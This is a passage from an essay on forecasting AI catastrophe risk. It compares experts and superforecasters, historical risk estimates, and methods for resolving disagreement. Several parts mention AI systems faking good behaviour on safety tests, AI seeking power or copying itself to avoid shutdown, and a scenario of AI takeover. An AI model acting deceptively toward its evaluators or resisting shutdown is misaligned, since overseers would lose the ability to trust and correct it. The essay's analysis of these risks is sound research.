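The four results all depended on the same rapid improvement in AI models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Counted once, they favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of a little under three, the typical ratio among the four. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65, but that would be correct only if the results were independent.

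The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. In all these examples the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

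The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor worried participants can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. Skill at forecasting three years ahead may have little to do with skill at forecasting eighty years ahead, or 38 questions may be too few to show a connection.

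More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, and some could be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, that would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only about 1.1.

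### Why predicting no change scores so well

Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

That result is weaker evidence for the outside view than it seems. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. On unlikely events, a forecaster who predicts no change will usually get an excellent score whether or not the risk is real.

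Forecasting tournaments often use the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose there are twenty unrelated disasters, each with a true 1% chance of happening before the scoring date. A forecaster who correctly says 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001 for each disaster that doesn't happen, and one who says 0% gets no penalty. There is an 82% chance that none of the twenty will happen, in which case the forecaster who said 0% scores better than the one who gave the correct probabilities.

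The accurate forecaster scores better in the long run, but by an average of only 0.0001 per question. Twenty disasters all failing to occur is only about 1.2 times as likely if they were impossible as if each had a 1% chance, so the 0% forecaster's impressive score is weak evidence that they were impossible.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, political analysts had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. They spent roughly a minute on each country.

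Specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for everyone else. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true frequency of new nuclear powers over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092).

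A likely reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years and very conspicuous equipment, so people who know how bombs are made know what to look for. This is good evidence that understanding causes can beat a base rate over decades, but the study is small. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear specialists, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving questions that people had a reasonable chance of getting right.

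The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Over 25 years, the specialists' average was 11% and the others' was 18%. There was no such use, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as though a nuclear war had broken out by 2007:

| | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war, as happened | 0.01 | 0.06 |
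| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

A single war would have reversed the ranking without any change in the forecasters' reasoning. People who thought deterrence was fragile gave higher estimates of the risk, so they were bound to score worse as long as there was no war, even if they were right about deterrence and the world was lucky.

The specialists' better record doesn't help much with longer-run forecasts either, because the two groups gave similar ones. For the hundred years to 2097, the specialists put the chance of nuclear use at 40% and the others put it at 42%.

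### Forecasts of AI progress

Predictions that AI's abilities would change little have been inaccurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH between 2021 and 2023. Todd reviewed forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress again. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

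Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

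Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether that would last, so many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Someone using base rates carefully would often do the same, because unusual runs tend to end. The faster progress continued, but a forecaster could have avoided the error by extending the newer trend, without any theory of how AI works. The result therefore supports favoring recent data over old data more than it supports favoring causal arguments over the historical record.

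The sceptics' expectation of slow change has been more accurate outside the laboratory. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that ends with AI killing most people, is a useful test of a detailed causal story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% using data up to July 2026. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Most quantities moved more slowly than predicted, but the scenario underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

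The scored predictions were about how capable AI would become and how much companies would earn from it. They do not test the claims that matter most for catastrophe, which are that the AI would turn on people and that it would win. A sceptic can accept every prediction and still doubt either claim. Todd also chose which forecasts to examine, and was one of the forecasters.

### What accurate forecasters write

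All these comparisons are between groups of people who differ in much more than method. Forecasters' written explanations allow a closer look at method. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to check 55,463 explanations from a 2011 to 2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning. They knew how every forecast had turned out.

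Reasoning about causes was far more common than statistical reasoning, which includes working out a base rate from similar cases. The first appeared in 77% of explanations and the second in 19%. To see which patterns went with accuracy, Karvetski and colleagues built a model that predicts a forecaster's accuracy from all the patterns together. The weights below show how much a forecaster's score changes, in standard deviations, when a pattern is one standard deviation more common and the others stay the same:

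| Pattern in the explanation | Weight |
|---|---|
| The number fits the explanation | +0.046 |
| Statistical reasoning | +0.001 |
| Statistical and causal reasoning together | 0 |
| Causal reasoning | −0.010 |
| Looking only at the present case, with no use of precedent | −0.027 |
| Oversimplifying | −0.036 |

The weights for statistical, causal and blended reasoning are all tiny. The zero for blended reasoning may be misleading, because the model drops any pattern that adds little to the others, and blended reasoning overlaps with both statistical and causal reasoning. Causal reasoning by itself didn't go with lower accuracy. Ignoring precedent had a larger negative weight, but people can think hard about causes and still check what happened in similar cases.

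An older measure, which uses the words in a forecaster's explanation to detect comparisons with past cases, provides somewhat better evidence for base rates. Its correlation with forecasters' accuracy was 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

The tournament's organisers also gave some forecasters, chosen at random, a short course in using reference classes and avoiding common biases. Among 413 newcomers, those who took the course later used more statistical reasoning and more blended reasoning than those who got no training, but they were no more accurate, with average scores of −0.12 and −0.13. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the questions were about events weeks or months away. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who adopt the recommended method will get better answers.

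Forecasters who rated each other's explanations were not very good at spotting accurate forecasts. They gave much higher marks to longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. They also paid little attention to extreme confidence, which was one of the clearest signs of a bad forecast.

### The Space Shuttle

Engineers have used both methods to estimate the risk of disasters that later happened. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, found that before the accident, working engineers at NASA tended to put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

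Few disputes about risk have been settled as clearly as the one over the space shuttle. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

The engineers relied on their knowledge of the machine, but counting past failures would have given much the same answer. The launch range's safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that very careful work might reduce it to a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, so the shuttle had to be far more reliable. Fouchier argued similarly about the record of laboratory accidents. In both cases there were good reasons to expect some improvement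 on the record, but very little evidence for one as large as claimed.

The shuttle's record supports both the engineers' judgement and the count of earlier rockets, and it discredits the low estimate that came from neither. Only someone who understood the booster seals could have said that the cold made that particular launch dangerous, but the count covered causes that nobody had identified. *Columbia* broke up in February 2003 because a piece of foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

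NASA later recalculated the risk of past shuttle flights using what it had learned from the accidents. It put the risk at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If that is right, even the engineers were too optimistic at first, and the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was only about 8%.

### Nuclear reactors

The shuttle managers had no real model, so nuclear power is a fairer test of what a careful causal model can do. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, that used fault trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

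The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies roughly one meltdown. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. Counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Adding the partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, brings the total to about a dozen. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of between three and twelve, depending on which events are counted.

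Even that judgment may be a little harsh, because Rasmussen's team studied two American designs and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet one. The team was also right about the likely causes of an accident, which was more useful than the overall number. Regulators had worried mainly about a large pipe breaking, but the study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water.

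The Fukushima accident showed the usual weakness of fault trees, which is that they can miss how one event disables several safeguards. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators, most of which were in basements. Using a longer historical record would have helped, because geologists had found sand carried far inland by a tsunami in 869. In 2008 the plant's owner had also calculated that a wave there could reach 15.7 metres, when the plant could withstand about six.

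Other analysts overestimated the risk. In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used near misses at American plants in the 1970s to estimate that a core would suffer severe damage once in 220 to 600 reactor-years. American plants have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Even the lower rate implies about seven in that time. Operators made many changes after Three Mile Island, so the plants may have become safer. The near misses may also have looked more dangerous than they were.

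Each method did reasonably well in these cases because people had plenty of evidence. Engineers could test valves, pumps and seals one at a time, and thousands of earlier rockets gave them a relevant failure rate. They could also correct their models after each accident, which is how NASA arrived at its later figures. For a takeover by AI, we have no failure rates for the individual steps and no earlier civilisations to count, and a correction after the first failure might come too late. We also can't tell from the accidents how well a reactor analyst's methods would work for a danger that plans ahead.

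The size of past errors may carry over to estimates of unprecedented catastrophes better than the methods do. Reactor analysts had good data on components, but their estimates were still off by about a factor of ten, some too high and some too low. People who estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe should expect to do worse. If the sceptics' 0.12% in the 2023 study were ten times too low, the true figure would be 1.2%, and if the worried group's 20% were ten times too high, it would be 2%.

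## Whether a better procedure could bring the two sides together

Months of paid argument did little to change either side's views. But the participants had other jobs and sometimes waited a week for a reply, so a better procedure might have achieved more. Economists have worked out the conditions under which perfectly rational people would have to agree, and those conditions limit what any procedure can do.

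### When rational people have to agree

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same prior, learn different things and update correctly, their current estimates of an event's probability must be equal if those estimates are *common knowledge*. Estimates are common knowledge when both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) calls the two people "like-minded" because they share a prior.

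People can reach agreement just by telling each other their estimates. Suppose someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 9, and Anna and Ben estimate the chance that it is a 3 or a 4. Anna knows only whether the card is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben knows only whether it is in the group 1–4, in the group 5–8, or a 9. The card is a 1, so Anna says one in three and Ben says one in two. Anna then repeats her estimate of one in three. If the card had been a 4, she would have worked that out from Ben's answer and said 100%. Ben therefore rules out the 4 and moves to one in three. They now agree, though neither has said which group the card is in. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a 1982 proof by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis that such exchanges always end in agreement. The number of steps is smaller than the number of different things the two people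 might have known, which here is six, three for each person.

The participants in the forecasting studies told each other their estimates many times. They didn't have perfect common knowledge, but that probably matters little, because *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that even a weakened form of it rules out large disagreements. People also make mistakes when they update. But the assumption of a shared prior fails most clearly, since the two camps in 2023 couldn't even agree which of their claims was the extraordinary one.

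In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what could have made two people's priors differ. If the cause was different experiences, they may once have had the same prior, and their apparent difference in priors is really a difference in evidence. A superforecaster may have spent years on questions where nothing dramatic happened, while an AI researcher spent those years watching machines do things that colleagues had called impossible. Each could in principle treat the other's experience as evidence, but twenty years of experience is hard to convey in an online discussion.

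Some of the things that lead people to a belief are poor evidence for it. The XPT's experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. Someone who suspects they would hold the opposite view if they had made different friends has a reason to trust their initial view less, though this alone doesn't determine how much they should revise it.

### The same evidence with different meanings

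Different priors wouldn't matter if enough evidence arrived. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who see the same evidence will eventually make the same predictions about what they will see next, as long as they agree about which events are impossible.

However, people can agree about future observations and still disagree about what explains them, as Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. Inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country may conclude that it has a secret weapons programme. If they find residue everywhere they look, they will start to suspect their instruments. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a tiny amount of doubt about what the evidence means can be enough to stop two people from ever agreeing.

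Suppose Anna and Ben watch an AI system take safety tests, and each starts 50% sure that it is dangerous. Both expect a dangerous system to fail half its tests, but allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would fake good behaviour and pass 99% of them. Their one small difference is that Anna expects a safe system to pass 99% of its tests and Ben expects 98%. The system passes 99%.

| Tests so far | Anna's probability that it is dangerous | Ben's probability that it is dangerous |
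|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2,200 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

A hundred tests are enough to rule out a dangerous system that isn't faking, so Anna and Ben both feel reassured. It takes thousands of tests to tell a 98% pass rate from a 99% one, and by then Ben thinks the record is too good for a safe system. They agree that the system will pass about 99% of its future tests, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict, but they disagree completely about whether it is dangerous. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people can likewise agree for a long time before they start to disagree.

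If Ben were sensible, he would begin to doubt the 98%. If he had allowed a 1 in 100 chance from the start that safe systems pass 99% of their tests, he would end up at about 9%, which is still ninety times Anna's figure. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that, in one standard case, lasting disagreement disappears as the doubts shrink if people give extreme possibilities very little weight, as a bell curve does.

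With AI, the doubts are larger. Christiano points out that AI systems can notice a test and adjust their behaviour, so a good result may not mean what it seems to. Someone who agrees with Anna about everything else, but thinks a dangerous system has an even chance of faking, will never put the risk below 33%, however many tests the system passes. More test results won't bring the two into agreement, but research on how often systems fake might.

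### Delphi rounds

In a *Delphi* study, experts give anonymous estimates with reasons, see how the rest of the group answered and why, and revise. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds help them notice when they have understood a question differently from others. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on three such rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts on AI risk, 214 completed all three.

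The experts met the study's strict test of consensus in 81% of the cases where their median answer was that a group, such as AI users, was extremely vulnerable to a particular risk. They disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, particularly for risks without a historical base rate, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements.

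The published averages can hide disagreement among the experts. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, under the study's much lower threshold. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how precisely the study measured that average, and individual experts' estimates could be much further apart.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi couldn't. Their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, not generalist forecasters, so it didn't test whether Delphi could bring the two sides together. The 2023 study had already tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk, with little success. Adversarial collaboration works best on misunderstandings, and by the end of that study each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

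### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called *double crux*. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that they also disagree about. Each of them would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. B is a double crux if the supporter would give up on uniforms after learning that B is false, and the opponent would accept them after learning that it is true. Ideally B is easier to check than A. If it isn't, the two people look for a crux of B, and so on, until they reach something they can research.

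CFAR counts finding B as progress even before anyone has checked it, because the two people now agree about what A depends on. This may be less progress than it sounds, because they can disagree more about B than they did about A. Suppose a sceptic and a worried forecaster agree that AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if B is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false. The sceptic gives B a probability of 0.04%, and the worried forecaster gives it 40%. Their estimates of the risk are then 0.12% and 20%, the medians from the 2023 study. If somebody found out whether B is true, both would move to 50% or both to 0.1%, and the disagreement would end. Until then, their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 for B, compared with about 170 for catastrophe.

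The participants in 2023 found no crux like this, since their best question would close only about 5% of the gap. Their disagreement was probably closer to another situation CFAR describes, in which each person has something like eight partial cruxes and would change their mind if any five went the other way.

CFAR admits that it can't fully explain how people find cruxes. Its double crux technique also requires humility, good faith and curiosity, which an organiser can encourage but not supply. In the CFAR handbook's version of *Double Crux*, Sabien lists Aumann's theorem among the ideas behind the technique and calls the account preliminary. Two people with different priors can follow every step and still disagree.

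### Trees of conditional forecasts

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic way of finding cruxes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. They could also assume that one event had happened and name another that would then matter, so the questions branched like a tree.

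The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each outcome would change their view of the risk. The questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

Even with a ninefold increase, however, the questions were not very informative. The most informative question for 2030 in that comparison was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election. On average, the answer would remove about 3.6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms.

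McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answers would change one person's estimate, not by how much they would narrow the gap between two people. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms. The experts also valued those questions, but were more interested than the superforecasters in whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. Because the experts were all very worried and the superforecasters fairly sceptical, the study can't show whether this difference comes from forecasting skill, training or level of worry.

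Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction alongside four of the most informative earlier events. A larger group might show whether the pattern holds for worried superforecasters and sceptical experts.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

Forecasters can also write down in advance what their new estimate will be if a particular event happens. Without such a record, a sceptic can explain away a warning sign after it appears, and a worried forecaster can explain away its absence.

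The event needs a precise definition. One question from McCaslin and colleagues is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable or destroy an AI that has sought power, for example by manipulating people or taking control of financial accounts. Forecasters' stated updates also have to be consistent with their present estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and promises to move to 5% after a warning sign can't consistently give the sign more than a 2.4% chance of appearing. A promise to make a large update may therefore reflect confidence that the sign will never appear.

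There is a little evidence about how forecasters respond when a warning sign appears. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of biological risk, the median expert said that AI passing the virology test would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet after AI had passed it, a different group of forecasters, who were predicting the results of the laboratory trial with novices, still gave a median of 0.3%. Because the groups were different, this doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they had predicted. The second group may also have doubted that a written test is a good guide to laboratory work, and the trial suggested that this doubt was justified. But if forecasters can reinterpret a warning sign so easily once it has appeared, they need to agree beforehand on what would count as one and what it would mean. McCaslin and colleagues want to check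 in 2030 whether their own forecasters change their minds by as much as they predicted.

Agreed warning signs could also help people agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. The sceptics in 2023 gave only about a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, so they would lose little by accepting strict limits on AI that take effect only after such a finding. The worried group thought the finding more likely, so it would value the agreed limits more. It might still object that the finding could come too late, or might never come if the system could deceive its evaluators.

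### Who changes their mind

These procedures are mostly for people who already have a considered view. People without one may change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, whose own figures for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument came to 77%, spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger of extinction from AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections and other questions in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience also asked questions.

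Before and after, the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer of the 89 people who completed both surveys rose from around 50% to around 70%. The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it the same | Lowered it |
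|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, too few to show that experts generally become less worried. It is a more reliable finding that estimates become harder to move as people learn more, because hearing a familiar argument again gives them no new evidence. This finding fits what happened in the XPT and the 2023 study.

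The audience had chosen to attend a talk on this subject, and some people may have felt they should report more worry afterwards. The event also moved newcomers further from typical specialist opinion, since the median answer was 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked a similar question without assuming unimpeded development. After about an hour, those who had previously heard only a little about the subject had also gained the most confidence in their answers.

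### Combining the estimates anyway

If the two sides won't change their estimates, someone else can still combine them. The simplest rule is to average them, which turns 0.12% and 20% into about 10%. Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, so the geometric mean is 1 to the square root of 832 × 4, or about 1 to 58. That is a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the simple average.

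There are good arguments for both rules. The simple average is correct for someone who thinks one of the two estimates is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that favours catastrophe by a factor of ten. The geometric mean gives 15% whether one combines the estimates before or after the update. The simple average gives 53% if one combines them first and 36% if one updates them first.

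The two rules also give different people more influence:

| Sceptic's estimate | Worried forecaster's estimate | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.0012% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.17% |
| 0.12% | 40% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

Choosing how to average the two sides' forecasts goes a long way towards choosing which side to believe. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic gives a far smaller probability. If the sceptic then divides their estimate by 100, the simple average hardly changes but the geometric mean falls tenfold. If the worried forecaster instead moves to 40%, the simple average roughly doubles but the geometric mean rises by only about 41%.

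If a sceptic averages the two sides' estimates, weighting each by its chance of being right, even a small weight on the higher one raises the result sharply. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% gives the worried group's 20% a 10% chance of being right. The new estimate is 10% × 20% + 90% × 0.1%, or about 2%, roughly twenty times the original. To stay at 0.12%, a sceptic can give the worried estimate at most a 0.6% chance of being right, even if the risk is otherwise zero. The sceptic therefore has to reject the causal argument almost entirely. By contrast, a worried forecaster who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right only lowers their estimate from 20% to about 10%.

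Sceptics can fairly reply that anyone could raise the sceptics' estimate by naming a high number. If they gave each of fifty unrelated predictions of catastrophe the same 10% chance of being right, and each prediction put the risk at 20%, they would have to accept a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe. People have made many such predictions, and all of them have failed, so sceptics can reasonably give very little weight to an argument that resembles the earlier ones.

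Sceptics still have to show that the argument about AI resembles them. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises took much of his argument seriously. They mainly doubted that a serious failure would grow until humanity lost control, so their very low overall estimate requires great confidence that this would not happen.

### Whether AI models can bridge the gap

An AI model can read both sides' arguments in a few minutes and has no reputation to defend, so it might seem well suited to combining the two methods. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) in September 2026. Every week, four leading models separately search the web and make forecasts, giving a short rationale and the main sources for each. AIRO then publishes the median forecast.

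On 10 September, the median forecast from four AI models was a 6% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. The lowest forecast was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since the median was 6%, the other two forecasts must have been between about 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the four were roughly similar.

That is a much narrower range than among people, but the models were probably trained on much of the same text, including writing from both sides, so their four forecasts are not independent. Their 6% is three times the human expert panel's 2% and eight times the 0.73% that superforecasters gave in the XPT, so it is not halfway between the two sides. The models' estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is also about twice the panel's, at 8.5% against 4.2%.

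AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary short-term questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on such questions. Any procedure based on cruxes needs conditional forecasts, because a crux is useful only if people can say how the answer would change their estimate of the risk. The best AI and human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

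Governments need causal forecasts too. If the Democrats win an election because the economy is bad, and the economy stays bad, a conditional forecast will link their victory to a weak economy even if they did nothing to cause it. Similarly, a new AI law might be associated with higher risk only because governments passed it in response to a frightening incident. Alexander describes a plan to test causal forecasting in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They could also replay a game often enough to learn the true probability of a rare disaster, which nobody can do with the real world.

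Models might also help by suggesting cruxes. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight models name a crux for each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far the market price moved when the answer to the crux became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models did better, so later models may improve on this result.

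A language model may be unable to predict its own cruxes, the factual questions on which its forecasts take different sides. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times and predict its cruxes from the same scouting reports. After they grouped questions that meant the same thing, only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and a real one. Randomly shuffling the labels would have given 39.2%. The result was similar for 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, although there the model predicted its cruxes without the web searches that informed its forecasts.

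The 2023 study relied on participants to name their cruxes. The method that worked for Reber and colleagues instead compared many separate explanations and identified where they differed. People may report their own reasoning more accurately than a small language model does, but the method could still be tried on the more than five million words of explanations that the Forecasting Research Institute already has from the XPT.

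Researchers could also use models to run an experiment that nobody has run on people. They would instruct a model to start from past cases in half of its runs and from a causal chain in the other half. If the estimates were far apart, the model would have reproduced the disagreement between the two methods rather than resolving it. A small difference would be less conclusive, because the model might have memorized the usual answer.

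The most encouraging result so far comes from psychology. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they do so even more when the faces belong to groups that are also minorities in their own community. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how language models sorted the competing claims, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. People did overestimate more when the groups were also minorities in their community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

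Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the AI-assisted collaboration with one that had no AI help, so the models may have mattered less than the experiments. Researchers can't run an experiment on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but they can test how often AI systems fake good behaviour in tests. The two camps could say in advance how each possible result would change their estimates.
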